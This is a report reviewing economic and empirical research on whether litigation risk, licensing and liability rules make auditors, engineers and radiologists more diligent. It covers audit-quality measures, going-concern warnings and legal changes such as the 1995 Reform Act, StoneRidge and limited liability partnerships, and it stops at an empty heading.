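# Do litigation risk and licensing make professional reviewers more diligent?

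## What could make a professional reviewer more careful, and how would it show?

In this report, a reviewer is a professional who judges things that other people cannot easily judge for themselves, and whose approval they rely on. An auditor examines a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they present its position fairly. Investors and lenders who will never see the ledgers act on that opinion. A licensed engineer checks design drawings and calculations, then stamps them with a seal to take legal responsibility for them. Builders, permit offices and eventually the people inside the building rely on that seal. A doctor reads a chest X-ray to decide whether it shows pneumonia, and the patient gets antibiotics or goes home.

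People who rely on a reviewer's approval can rarely see how much work went into it. Patients buy most treatments so seldom that they learn too late whether the doctor was any good, as Danzon (1991) explains in *Liability for Medical Malpractice*, and a few well-informed patients do not protect the rest if doctors can tell who is informed. Investors have a similar problem, because a careless audit and a thorough one can end in the same standard wording. The public wants reviewers to be diligent, meaning that they put in effort that makes them better at telling sound work from defective work. Because the public cannot observe diligence directly, it puts pressure on reviewers and hopes this will make them more diligent.

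Liability is the most familiar pressure. Someone who loses by a bad approval can sue, although winning takes more than a bad result. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) lists what an American patient has to prove: that the doctor owed a duty of care, that the doctor fell short of professional standards, that this caused the injury, and that the law can compensate that kind of injury. Licensing adds a second pressure, because the state board that grants permission to practise can take it away. A third is public naming, which ties the approval to an individual. In the United States the firm is legally responsible for an audit, but in Taiwan, according to *Does Litigation Experience Improve Audit Partners' Audit Quality?* (Chang, 2026), two accountants sign each public company's audit report and answer for it personally. Naming matters most for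 the engagement partner, the individual in an audit firm who leads a particular audit and answers for it. The last pressure is reputation, which works without any official because clients leave and colleagues stop referring work.

Danzon describes licensing, peer review and reputation as coarse screens, which can keep out incompetent and persistently bad practitioners. But a radiologist keeps the same licence whether she spends ten seconds or two minutes on a scan. Liability could in theory penalise carelessness in a single case, which is much of the reason people hope it will make reviewers more careful.

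### How a penalty could produce effort

The standard economic account treats care as something a person buys. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h for the harm an accident does. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. At that point one more dollar of care cuts expected harm by exactly one dollar:

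−p′(x)h = 1

Reviewers usually find more problems in the first hours of checking than in later ones, so it makes sense to stop before reaching perfect safety.

A reviewer weighs a different sum. Here p(x) is the chance of a miss, a defective item that the reviewer approves. Let q be the chance that the miss comes to light and someone holds the reviewer liable, and L what the reviewer then personally loses. The reviewer's own costs are x + p(x)qL, and a self-interested reviewer stops where

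−p′(x)qL = 1

Suppose another hour of checking costs $200 and cuts the chance of a miss by one percentage point, and a miss costs other people $100,000. The hour would prevent $1,000 in expected harm. A reviewer who had to pay the full $100,000 for every miss would do the extra checking. If only one miss in ten led to liability, and the reviewer lost $20,000 each time because an insurer covered the rest, the hour would save the reviewer only $20 in expected penalties, so the reviewer would skip it. When the probability of liability, q, is low, Shavell proposes raising damages from the harm, h, to h/q, so that the few defendants whom victims identify also pay for the misses nobody traced.

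Litigation risk, the chance of a suit combined with the loss it would cause, is the part of the formula that comes from the courts. Schwartz and Komesar (1978), in *Doctors, Damages and Deterrence*, described it as a signal to doctors of how much to invest in avoiding mishaps. L is larger than the payment a defendant makes, because a suit also brings stress, lost time and damage to reputation. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that insurance does not cover these. Losing a licence or a client enters the formula in the same way.

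People tend to forget the term p′(x), the amount by which effort reduces misses. If most errors are slips by people who are already trying, or come from badly organised hospitals, a heavier penalty can do little to prevent them. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, doubt that a lack of outside motivation causes most medical errors. They warn that the threat of a suit may crowd out doctors' concern for their patients and pride in mastering their field.

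The formula also leaves out the negligence rule that governs most professional liability, under which reviewers pay only if their care fell below a standard. If courts set that standard at the ideal level and measured care without error, every reviewer would meet it exactly, because that would be cheaper than paying damages. Danzon points out that medicine would then have no malpractice, no claims and no demand for malpractice insurance. Yet experts who examined the records of 31,429 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 judged that negligence had injured about one in a hundred.

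Professionals practice defensively, adding tests, warnings or refusals that protect them without improving results, partly because courts make mistakes. Courts can misjudge how careful someone was or set the standard of care too high, and Shavell notes that such errors can lead people to take excessive care. A reviewer who fears a mistaken verdict has a reason to take any precaution a court can see, whether or not it helps find defects.

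Penalties can also make different groups of people more careful. General deterrence is greater care by everyone who could face a penalty, while specific deterrence is greater care by those who have already faced an accusation or a penalty. Researchers can test general deterrence by studying a change in the law, which alters the threat for a whole profession at once. To test specific deterrence, they have to follow the same individuals before and after a suit, and Chang found few studies that do so. Comparing auditors whom investors have sued with other auditors is not enough, because those who were sued may have been worse auditors all along.

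### Three responses that can look alike

A reviewer under heavier pressure can respond with more diligence, such as by reading the contract behind the invoice, redoing the load calculation, or looking at the scan for longer. The reviewer can instead lower the threshold, the amount of suspicion needed before flagging an item. This takes almost no effort and reduces misses, but it raises false alarms, which are sound items that the reviewer rejects or flags. The reviewer can also turn risky work away. Shavell's model covers this response too, since it separates how much care people take each time from how often they engage in the activity. When courts err, every additional job carries some risk that care cannot remove, which the reviewer can avoid by declining the job.

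A hypothetical reviewer receives 1,000 submissions, of which 50 are defective. At first the reviewer catches 30 of the 50 and wrongly rejects 38 of the 950 sound ones. Then the penalty for missing a defective submission goes up. The table shows three possible results. In the last row, the reviewer declines to review the 100 riskiest submissions, 20 of them defective, and treats the other 900 as before.

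| | Submissions reviewed | Defects caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 38 |
| Lower threshold | 1,000 | 38 | 12 | 114 |
| More diligence | 1,000 | 38 | 12 | 38 |
| Refusal of risky work | 900 | 18 | 12 | about 35 |

A researcher who counts only defects caught cannot distinguish a lower threshold from more diligence (the second and third rows), although the reviewer is right about one rejection in four with a lower threshold and one in two with more diligence. A researcher who counts only misses cannot distinguish either response from the other or from refusal. Refusal may have achieved nothing for the public, because the 20 defective submissions have gone to someone else or to no one.

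Lowering the threshold can be worthwhile, depending on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the example, it avoids 8 misses but adds 76 false alarms, or 9.5 for each miss avoided. That could be a good trade when inspecting a bridge. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) estimates how radiologists weigh the two errors, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Its model implies that the average radiologist treats a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. By those weights, the lower threshold in the example would do more harm than good.

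The same work best shows that skill and threshold can be told apart in real data. The hospitals assigned scans to radiologists more or less at random, so differences in results came mostly from the radiologists and not from their patients. Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases of it. If the radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in threshold, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer. Less skilled radiologists seem to know that their readings are unreliable and to compensate by flagging more scans, which does not fully make up for their lower skill. Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39 percent of the variation in radiologists' decisions and 78 percent of the variation in their patients' outcomes.

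Nobody in that research was responding to a new penalty, so it cannot settle how litigation affects reviewers. It does give reason to doubt that a high rate of flagging shows vigilance. The more skilled radiologists also spent more time on their reports, even though they wrote shorter ones, which hints that effort matters as well as talent.

### What researchers count

The worked example assumes that somebody knows which 50 submissions are defective, but in practice hardly anyone does. Chan and colleagues could see misses, because untreated patients came back with pneumonia within ten days. They could not see false alarms directly, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia. Similarly, when an engineer rejects a sound beam, the result is a thicker beam and a larger bill, neither of which shows that the rejection was a mistake.

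Researchers on auditing use indirect measures, and the most intuitive is the restatement, a company's correction of accounts it has already published. If the accounts were wrong, the auditor missed something. But a company restates its accounts only if someone finds the error. Erica Williams, then chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, made this point in remarks reported in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality*. She said that errors a poor audit leaves in place may surface only when the company changes auditors, and that a client's own controls may produce correct accounts while its auditor does very little.

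The regulator prefers to look at the work itself, so its inspectors take a sample of audits and record where the auditor gathered too little evidence. Inspections and restatements give very different pictures of the profession. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, found that serious restatements in the United States have been relatively rare since 2007, against a commonly used benchmark of five percent, while inspectors were reporting deficiencies in 46 percent of inspections. Both findings can be true, because gathering too little evidence on honest and competently prepared accounts leads to a bad inspection but no restatement. Inspections are therefore the closer measure of diligence, while restatements are the closer measure of whether investors suffered.

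Another substitute comes from accruals, the part of reported profit that has not yet been received or paid in cash. Managers who want to flatter their results often adjust accruals, because these involve estimates. Researchers predict the level they would expect for a company of that type and treat the remainder, the abnormal accruals, as a sign of accounts that a stricter auditor would have challenged. The measure is popular largely because it is available for almost every listed company every year. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, checked 14 common measures, including total but not abnormal accruals, against what regulators and investors' lawyers had alleged about 294 specific audits. Restatements predicted all six of the most frequent complaints. Total accruals also predicted all six when tested alone, but only one when the other measures were in the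 same regression. This benchmark is a problem for studies of litigation because it consists of accusations, most of which ended in settlement, so a measure that predicts them may partly track what gets auditors taken to court.

Audit fees are even harder to interpret. A higher fee may pay for more hours of work, or, as Rajgopal and colleagues observe, the auditor may be charging a risky client more as a kind of self-insurance.

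Going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year, come closest to the worked example, because a year later everyone can see whether the company survived. In the accounting literature, a failure without a warning is a Type II error (a miss), and a warning to a company that survives is a Type I error (a false alarm). Chang compared warnings with outcomes for financially distressed public companies in Taiwan from 1999 to 2023. In 233 cases the company went bankrupt within the following year, and in 132 of them, or 57 percent, the auditor had given no warning. In another 27,888 cases the company did not fail, and auditors had warned about 780 of those, just under 3 percent. Even at that low rate, almost nine in ten warnings went to companies that survived. "Error" is a harsh word for some of those warnings, which were surely reasonable, since a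 company can be in real danger and still survive.

Researchers who measure both misses and false alarms can tell whether auditors responded to a lawsuit by becoming more cautious or by learning something. Greater caution reduces misses but increases false alarms, while learning reduces one kind of error without increasing the other. Many researchers have counted only warnings. Zhang and Gunny, for instance, include readiness to issue a going-concern opinion among their three measures of quality in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*. Chang objects to that kind of count in Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), who found more warnings where litigation risk was higher, because the result is consistent with either better auditing or greater caution. Aobdia gives another reason to doubt the measure in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*. Inspectors were more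 likely to find deficiencies in audits that ended in a going-concern opinion, as if some auditors had used the warning as a disclaimer.

A population's death rate is a poor measure of how diligent its doctors are. Frakes and Jena (2015) point out in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* that it also depends on income, living conditions, habits and access to care, which hide any effect of diligence. They instead measured deaths in hospital after events such as heart attacks, adjusted for how ill the patients were; hospital admissions that good outpatient care should prevent; cancer screening; and injuries to mothers in childbirth. Other researchers use patient safety indicators, counts of avoidable complications that a US federal agency designed for use with hospital billing records. Those records omit many injuries and contain only what a hospital chose to code.

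### Comparing places and reading a result of zero

Even a perfect measure of quality would not by itself show whether legal pressure improves care, because doctors who give worse care may also face more claims. Sage and Underhill raise this problem about a well-known review by Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, which covers 37 studies. In 21 of them, the measure of legal pressure included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance, all of which can result from bad care as well as encourage better care. These two effects could offset each other and hide a real deterrent effect.

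Researchers can also test the effect of liability by studying changes in the law. Many American states have adopted a damage cap, a legal limit on what an injured person can recover, often only for pain and suffering. A cap makes a suit less costly for the doctor and less attractive to the patient's lawyer, so if liability makes doctors careful, injuries should rise after a state adopts one. Suppose injuries rise from 10 to 13 per thousand hospital stays in states with a new cap, and from 10 to 11 in the other states over the same years. Whatever raised injuries in the other states probably raised them in the capped states too, so the researcher subtracts 1 from 3 and attributes the remaining 2 injuries per thousand stays to the cap. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that a new rule affects with the change in a group that it does not.

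*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), a well-known application of this method, found more preventable injuries in hospitals after caps were introduced. An early version compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that had none in that period, according to Engstrom (2015), writing for Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship. The comparison relies on the assumption that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the caps. Zabinski and Black conceded that some other change in health care or regulation might explain the result.

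Difference-in-differences still requires weaker assumptions than a comparison of states in a single year, where any lasting difference between, say, Texas and New York can be mistaken for an effect of the law. Courtemanche and Garuccio, who reviewed more than a hundred pieces of evidence on such laws, give it more weight for that reason. But when states adopt a rule at different dates, the usual calculation partly compares late adopters with early ones, which biases the estimate if the effect varies between states or builds up over time. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that most of the older work predates a known correction for this bias.

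A large share of studies on liability report a null result, meaning that the researcher could not distinguish the effect from zero. Of 20 studies of patient deaths outside obstetrics in the review by Mello and colleagues, 15 found no evidence of a link with liability risk. Those 15 are not necessarily evidence that liability has no effect, because a study can also produce a null when its data are too few or too noisy to detect one. The confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, helps to distinguish the two cases. If the estimate is zero and the interval runs from a 1 percent fall in injuries to a 1 percent rise, the study rules out any important effect, whereas an interval of 30 percent either way rules out very little. Frakes and Jena's result on damage caps is an informative null, because the estimate is small and its interval lies close around zero.

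Courtemanche and Garuccio admit that sorting nulls into these two kinds is often subjective. When half the studies of a law find a benefit and half find none, they conclude that the law helps in "at least some cases", which is vague but hard to improve on.

Even a precise estimate of zero effect may be good evidence about a particular reform but rather weak evidence about deterrence, because the law may have changed while the pressure on doctors did not. Frakes and Jena note that researchers have not consistently found fewer lawsuits after caps on damages, and Sage and Underhill note that doctors often do not know their state's law.

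In auditing, the bigger problem is that there are few failures to study. Chang's 25 years of Taiwanese data contain 233, and fewer than 30 of those involved a signing accountant whom investors had already sued. With so few cases, a moderate improvement could appear or disappear if a few companies had failed in a different year.

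## Do auditors work better when the law exposes them to larger claims?

How much an auditor stands to lose from a bad audit depends on who may sue, what they have to prove, how much of the loss a court can make the auditor pay, and whether claimants can reach the partners' own savings. Legislatures and courts have changed all of these rules. Researchers have compared audits from before and after such changes, and audits done at the same time under different rules.

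American auditors can be sued under both federal and state law. Federal securities law protects people who buy and sell shares, and those who sue under its main anti-fraud rule have to show that the auditor intended to deceive. State law covers ordinary negligence and mostly concerns an auditor's clients and their lenders. Much of the research also separates the largest international firms from the rest. There were six of these firms in the 1990s, and there are now four, known as the Big 4 (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). They have more money than smaller firms, so they are more attractive defendants.

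### Fewer warnings after 1995

In December 1995 the US Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which made it harder for investors to bring class actions and reduced what auditors could owe. Suppose investors had lost $100 million, a court held the auditor 10 percent responsible, and the company had no money left. The auditor could have owed the whole $100 million under the old rule, but would usually owe $10 million under the Act's rule of proportionate liability. The change mattered most when a client had gone bankrupt, and those are also the cases in which a going-concern opinion would have helped investors.

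Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act*, examined the last audit reports of 383 listed companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. After allowing for each company's financial stress, size, any default on its debts, and delays in reporting and filing, they found that auditors were less likely to warn of failure after the 1995 Reform Act, so a larger share of bankruptcies came without a warning. Geiger (2001), in a summary for accountants, *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, reported that the drop came among companies with milder financial problems, where auditors had more discretion. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2006), in *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments*, found the same decline in 694 bankruptcies between 1991 and 2001, and it was steepest at the Big 6 audit firms.

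Those samples contain only companies that failed, so they cannot show what happened to false alarms. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment*, instead studied 1,871 financially stressed companies. Warnings were less likely in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely still in 1999–2000. If auditors were warning about struggling companies less often and also missing more failures, they had probably raised their threshold for issuing a warning. They may also have been doing less work, but a higher threshold alone could explain the figures.

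Some evidence suggests that auditors also became more lenient about the accounts themselves. Chang's literature review cites Lee and Mande (2003), who found that clients of the largest audit firms reported higher abnormal accruals after the Act.

However, the case against the Act rests heavily on timing. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, object that the Act changed the law for every American auditor at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The major firms had also switched to a more protective form of partnership in 1994, so the two kinds of relief came almost together. The further drop in warnings by 1999–2000 could mean that auditors were slow to realise how safe they had become, or that warnings were declining for some unrelated reason. On the other hand, auditors gave fewer warnings even though the Act also wrote into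 law their duty to assess a client's survival, which should have produced more.

The pattern reversed for a while after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 increased auditors' responsibilities. Chang's review cites research showing that misses fell steeply after the law, then climbed back to their earlier level over several years. The law followed a wave of accounting scandals, so auditors had more than one reason to be nervous. If they had learned to audit better, the improvement would probably have lasted longer.

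### Which outsiders may sue for negligence

States differ on who may sue an auditor, so comparing them provides the control group that the 1995 Act lacks. Suppose a bank lends $5 million based on audited accounts that turn out to be wrong. According to Minnesota State University Moorhead, some states let the bank sue for negligence only if, before the audit, the auditor knew the bank by name and knew it would be a main recipient of the report. Others let it sue if the auditor knew that such a lender would rely on the report. In 1983, New Jersey's courts went further and allowed suits by anyone whose reliance the auditor could have foreseen.

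Two large states later narrowed their rules sharply. California did so in 1992, when its Supreme Court decided *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, a case about whether an auditor owes a duty of care to anyone except the client. New Jersey followed in 1995. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, used both changes in a difference-in-differences comparison. After the rules narrowed, distressed companies in the two states became less likely to receive going-concern opinions, relative to similar companies elsewhere. More generally, auditors issued these opinions more often in states with stricter liability.

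This is better evidence than the national before-and-after comparisons that liability itself causes warnings, though Chang's objection to counting warnings alone still applies.

Auditors have a reason to warn investors that has little to do with accuracy. If the company later fails, investors will find it hard to argue that nobody told them. *Breaking bad news may deter suits* (2013), an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes how Steven Kaplan and David Williams tested whether warnings give auditors this protection. Auditors tend to warn about the companies most likely to end up in court anyway, so simply comparing companies with and without warnings would be misleading. Kaplan and Williams therefore estimated the decision to warn and the chance of a suit together, and concluded that warnings do deter suits. Chang adds that warnings can also reduce what an auditor pays,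 and that in one experiment a high-quality audit was not enough to protect an auditor after a client failed. An auditor worried about liability might reasonably decide that adding a warning offers better protection than doing more audit work.

### Whether the extra warnings were accurate

Gu, Simunic and Hui (2018), in the working paper *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives*, put this reasoning into a formula. Their auditor has finished all the testing and must decide whether to add a warning. Let p be the probability that the client will fail, F what a false alarm costs the auditor (for example, because an angry client leaves), λ the chance of a suit after a miss, and W the auditor's wealth at stake in that suit. Staying silent then has an expected cost of pλW, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The two are equal when

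p = F / (λW + F)

and the auditor warns whenever the client's chance of failure is above that level.

Suppose a false alarm costs an audit firm $1 million, and a small firm has $5 million at stake. If one missed failure in ten leads to a suit, the firm warns only when it puts the chance of failure above 67 percent. If one in five leads to a suit, that threshold falls to 50 percent. A large firm with $50 million at stake and an 80 percent chance of a suit already warns at 2.4 percent, and raising that chance to 90 percent only lowers its threshold to 2.2 percent. More litigation risk should therefore change small firms' behaviour most, if they start out with little to fear from lawsuits. In this model, warnings increase only because the threshold falls, not because auditors do more work or learn more about the client.

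To test the model, Gu and colleagues used differences between federal judges. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents tend to be friendlier to investors who sue. For each of the twelve regional appeals circuits, the researchers calculated the chance that a random panel of three judges would have a majority of Democratic appointees. In a circuit with 5 such judges out of 12, for instance, the chance is 36 percent. The measure tracks the risk of a suit. Huang, Hui and Li (2019), in *Federal Judge Ideology*, found that companies in liberal circuits (upper quartile) were 33.5 percent more likely to face a securities class action than companies in conservative ones (lower quartile).

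The sample covered 5,134 American listed companies between 2001 and 2014. It had 17,073 yearly observations, all from years in which the company made a loss or its operations used up cash. The researchers counted a warning only if the company had not received one the year before, then checked whether the company went bankrupt in the following year.

| Where judges were more liberal | Big 4 auditors | Smaller audit firms |
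|---|---|---|
| Warnings | No detectable change | More |
| False alarms | No detectable change | More |
| Misses | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Audit fees | Higher | Higher, and by more |

Smaller audit firms gave a first warning to about 10 percent of distressed clients. A typical difference in the judges (one standard deviation) raised that share by 0.88 percentage points, or roughly one extra warning for every 114 clients. The increase persisted when the researchers compared each company with itself as the judges on its circuit's court changed.

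Smaller firms seem only to have lowered their threshold for issuing warnings, although the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Very few distressed companies go bankrupt within a year, so almost any increase in warnings will also increase false alarms, even if auditors have become better at judging which companies are in danger. The row for misses is more informative, but with so few bankruptcies, a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, if smaller firms had been investigating more thoroughly, one would hope to see some sign of it in that row.

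Li, Qi and Zhang (2024), in *The impacts of federal judge ideology on auditor litigation risk*, also compared auditors facing different judges, but examined the quality of the audited accounts as well as going-concern opinions. Where liberal judges dominated, auditors were more likely to be sued and paid more when they were. They issued more going-concern opinions and charged higher fees, but Li and colleagues found no evidence that the quality of the accounts changed. This suggests that clients were paying more to cover the auditors' legal risk, though the auditors may have done extra work that made no measurable difference.

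Auditors can also become more willing to warn for reasons unrelated to the courts. Blay, Moon and Paterson found in *There's no place like home* (2016) that smaller audit firms were up to 6 percent more likely to give a first warning if other auditors in their state had issued many warnings the year before. These auditors, too, produced more false alarms without reducing misses.

### Whether the accounts improved

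Predicting bankruptcy is a small part of an auditor's job, and most of the work is checking whether the figures are right. An auditor could respond to liability by checking the figures more carefully and still be no better at predicting which companies will fail.

The best evidence that auditors work better when they face larger claims comes from *The effect of auditor litigation risk on clients' access to bank debt* (Chy, De Franco and Su, 2021), which examines changes in state rules that took effect at different times. When a change exposed auditors to more claims from outsiders, their clients reported lower accruals, received more going-concern opinions and restated their accounts less often. The clients' accruals also predicted later cash flows better. Banks lent to these companies more often, lent them larger sums and charged them less.

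Some of these results could also arise if auditors simply had a lower threshold for objecting. An auditor can bring accruals down by rejecting every optimistic estimate, including the justified ones. It is harder to explain this way why accruals became better predictors, because uniform pessimism would not make them more informative. Auditors, or clients expecting tougher questions, seem to have produced more accurate estimates. The fall in restatements also suggests greater accuracy, although companies restate only the errors that someone finds.

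The cheaper loans are more ambiguous evidence that audits improved. A bank that can sue the auditor has a second source of repayment if the borrower fails, so it may offer better terms even if the audit is no better. Chy and colleagues also found that lenders wrote more covenants into their contracts. Covenants are conditions the borrower must meet, often tied to figures in its accounts, so their wider use suggests that banks trusted the figures more, as well as valuing the right to sue. The rules changed at different dates, so the estimates may also have the bias that affects staggered comparisons of state laws.

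Other studies of state rules mostly found similar results, but used measures less closely tied to accuracy. Chang cites Al-Hadi and colleagues (2023), who found fewer restatements in states with stricter auditor liability, although lasting differences between the states could account for some of that. Gaver, Paterson and Pacini (2012), in *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, studied loss reserves, the money insurers set aside for claims they expect to pay, using 3,107 observations of privately held American insurers from 1993 to 2004. According to Chang, financially weak insurers held larger reserves in stricter states. Larger reserves are safer for policyholders, but an auditor can demand them without estimating the claims more accurately.

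Two quasi-experiments use the same kind of change in auditors' legal liability. Owusu and Lin, in *Does Auditor Litigation Risk Constrain Corporate Tax Avoidance?* (2025), found that companies avoided less tax when their auditors faced more liability, and avoided more in California and New Jersey, where auditors faced less. Much tax avoidance is legal, so this probably reflects caution more than the discovery of errors. Lu, Sui and colleagues, in *The effect of auditor litigation risk on analyst coverage decisions* (2025), found that more financial analysts followed a company when its auditors faced greater liability. The effect was larger for companies that disclosed little or whose auditors had a history of poor work. Those companies' audits had the most room to improve, so diligence is a more plausible explanation than in the tax study, although analysts' interest is a very indirect measure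 of it.

American law also treats the sale of new shares more strictly than later reporting. When a company first sells shares to the public, its auditor faces the Securities Act of 1933, under which investors do not have to prove an intent to deceive. Within a year or two, the company's annual reports come mainly under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 instead. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008), in *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees*, found that audited accruals before the offering were negative on average and lower than those afterwards, even though a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to inflate its profits.

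Auditors also charged more for work on the offering than for later audits, and a substantial part of the fee was associated with their exposure under the 1933 Act. Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that stricter liability raises both quality and fees. The higher fees could pay for more work or compensate for more risk. The negative accruals show that auditors did not give in to optimistic managers, but accounts can also be too pessimistic, and the study did not measure whether these were. A company going public also comes under scrutiny from underwriters, lawyers and a regulator, any of whom might restrain it.

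Liability may also matter less than it did in the 1990s, because the regulator, the PCAOB, now inspects American auditors regularly. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?* (2025), Chen, Moul and Reffett examined 34,559 yearly observations from 2005 to 2019. They found that litigation risk was associated with better audits, but the association was weaker where inspectors had reported more deficiencies.

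### Riskier clients after StoneRidge

In January 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled in StoneRidge, a case that investors had brought against two suppliers of a cable company. It held that secondary parties are not liable when the companies they work with mislead investors, as the Journal of Accountancy reported in *High Court Bars Secondary Liability in Securities Case* (2008). The ruling also made it harder to bring auditors into class actions. It is useful to researchers because the case did not involve a failed audit. A scandal that leads to lawsuits usually damages the auditor's reputation as well, so researchers can't tell whether the lawsuits or the damage to reputation made auditors more careful.

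Brown, Heron and colleagues (2022), in *StoneRidge Investment Partners v. Scientific Atlanta*, first looked at share prices. Companies with Big 4 auditors lost about 0.44 percent of their value relative to others, or roughly $14 million for a company worth $3.2 billion. The loss was greater if the company had little cash, had previously received a going-concern opinion, or was already likely to face a suit. Investors in such companies had apparently valued the auditor partly because it could compensate them for losses. This supports the suspicion that some of the cheaper borrowing in Chy and colleagues' results reflected the same kind of insurance.

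*How Has Decreased Litigation Risk Changed U.S. Audit Firm Behavior?*, a summary of the work written for Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that Big 4 firms became more willing to accept clients with a high risk of litigation and less likely to drop existing ones. Auditors charged these clients lower fees and gave them fewer going-concern opinions. The researchers take the decline in these opinions as a sign of lower audit quality.

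The change in clients is the more convincing result. Audit firms that had turned risky companies away accepted them once the litigation risk fell. Brown and colleagues note that client switching is close to zero-sum, so any risky clients the Big 4 gain may have to come from smaller firms. Whether investors benefited depends on whether Big 4 firms audit risky companies better than the previous auditors did. If they do, heavy liability had been keeping the better auditors away from the companies that most needed them.

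The fall in warnings is harder to interpret, because the ruling came at the start of the financial crisis. Chang cites research in which false alarms were already less common in 2007–08 than in 2005–06, while misses stayed about the same. The crisis may therefore have changed how auditors warned, regardless of the law. Brown and colleagues partly address this by focusing on high-risk clients, but the crisis may have affected those companies differently from others. Even if the ruling reduced warnings, some of the warnings it prevented may have been false alarms.

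### When partners' own savings are safe

The changes discussed so far all affected how much money an audit firm could lose, whereas limited liability partnerships (LLPs) protect the partners' private property. Lennox and Li describe a firm with $50 million that loses a suit for $150 million. In a traditional partnership, the firm loses its $50 million, and the partners, including those who had nothing to do with the audit, can lose up to $100 million of their own. In an LLP, the firm still loses its $50 million, but only the negligent partner's private assets are at risk.

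Limited liability partnerships (LLPs) give partners less reason to check one another's work or to pay for training and quality control. But they give partners more reason to do their own audits well, because careful work protects their personal assets more reliably than in a traditional partnership, where an auditor could still lose a house over a colleague's mistake. Economic theory does not determine which effect should be larger.

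Britain allowed audit firms to become limited liability partnerships (LLPs) in 2001, after open claims against the Big Six there had risen from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993. Lennox and Li studied 392,987 audits by 95 firms from 1999 to 2008, using difference-in-differences to compare the 38 firms that became LLPs with the 57 that did not. They found no significant change in how often the new LLPs issued modified opinions, which are audit reports that depart from the standard clean wording. Abnormal accruals and a separate measure of accrual quality did not change significantly either. Clients seemed unconcerned, as the LLPs neither lost market share nor cut their fees. The one clear change was a shift towards publicly traded clients, which carry more litigation risk than private ones, similar to the Big 4's response to StoneRidge.

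The firms chose whether to convert to LLPs, and those that did were larger and had riskier clients. All 14 converts that answered a questionnaire said they wanted to protect their partners' assets. Eight of the 11 respondents that had not converted said an important reason was to keep their own accounts private, since an LLP has to publish them. This motive makes the comparison somewhat more believable, because a wish for privacy has little to do with how well a firm audits.

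The British change removed the threat to the engagement partner's colleagues but left the partner's own assets at risk, so the result does not show that personal liability is unimportant. It suggests that either the threat had not made partners watch one another very closely, or better work on their own audits made up for less watching. Public companies also made up only 2.67 percent of the audits. Private companies have fewer outsiders relying on their accounts, and therefore fewer potential claimants, so auditors may have felt little legal pressure on most of these audits even before the change.

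Evidence from other countries is thinner. Chi and Pan (2021), whom Chang cites, found no significant effect on modified opinions or abnormal accruals when Japanese audit firms became LLPs. Japanese auditors already faced a smaller threat of litigation. An insurance underwriter's 1997 index, which Lennox and Li reproduce, rated the threat to audit firms at 15 in the United States, 10 in Britain and just under 5 in Japan. In the United States, companies going public had to sell their shares at a larger discount after the big audit firms became LLPs in 1994, which might mean that investors trusted the audits less. But every audit firm in that sample converted in the same year, so again there was no control group.

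Lennox and Li discuss research by Firth, Mo and Wong (2012) on Chinese audits from 2000 to 2004, when some audit firms were unlimited partnerships and others were limited companies. The partnerships were more likely to issue modified opinions. This result differs from the British one, perhaps because a limited company protects the private assets of everyone in it, including the person who was negligent. Lennox and Li also suggest that liability mattered more in China because other safeguards on audit quality were weaker.

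From 2010, China required its audit firms to convert from limited companies to LLPs, which again exposed negligent auditors' own assets. He, Pan and Tian, in *Legal Liability, Government Intervention, and Auditor Behaviour*, found that auditors then became more likely to issue modified opinions. Every firm had to convert, so there was no lasting control group, but it is encouraging that the effect appeared both when liability was reduced and when it was restored.

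The Chinese and British results together suggest that auditors respond much more to a threat to their own property than to a threat to their colleagues' property. They do not show that auditors became more diligent, because a modified opinion, like a going-concern opinion, protects the auditor whether or not it is right, and these comparisons did not establish how many of the opinions were justified.

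Claimants do not always pursue partners' assets, even when the law allows it. Legal action over audits in Hong Kong rarely includes individual partners, but Insurance Journal (2026) reported in June that liquidators had included them in action over PwC's audits of Evergrande, the failed Chinese property developer.

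## Do auditors improve after they are sued?

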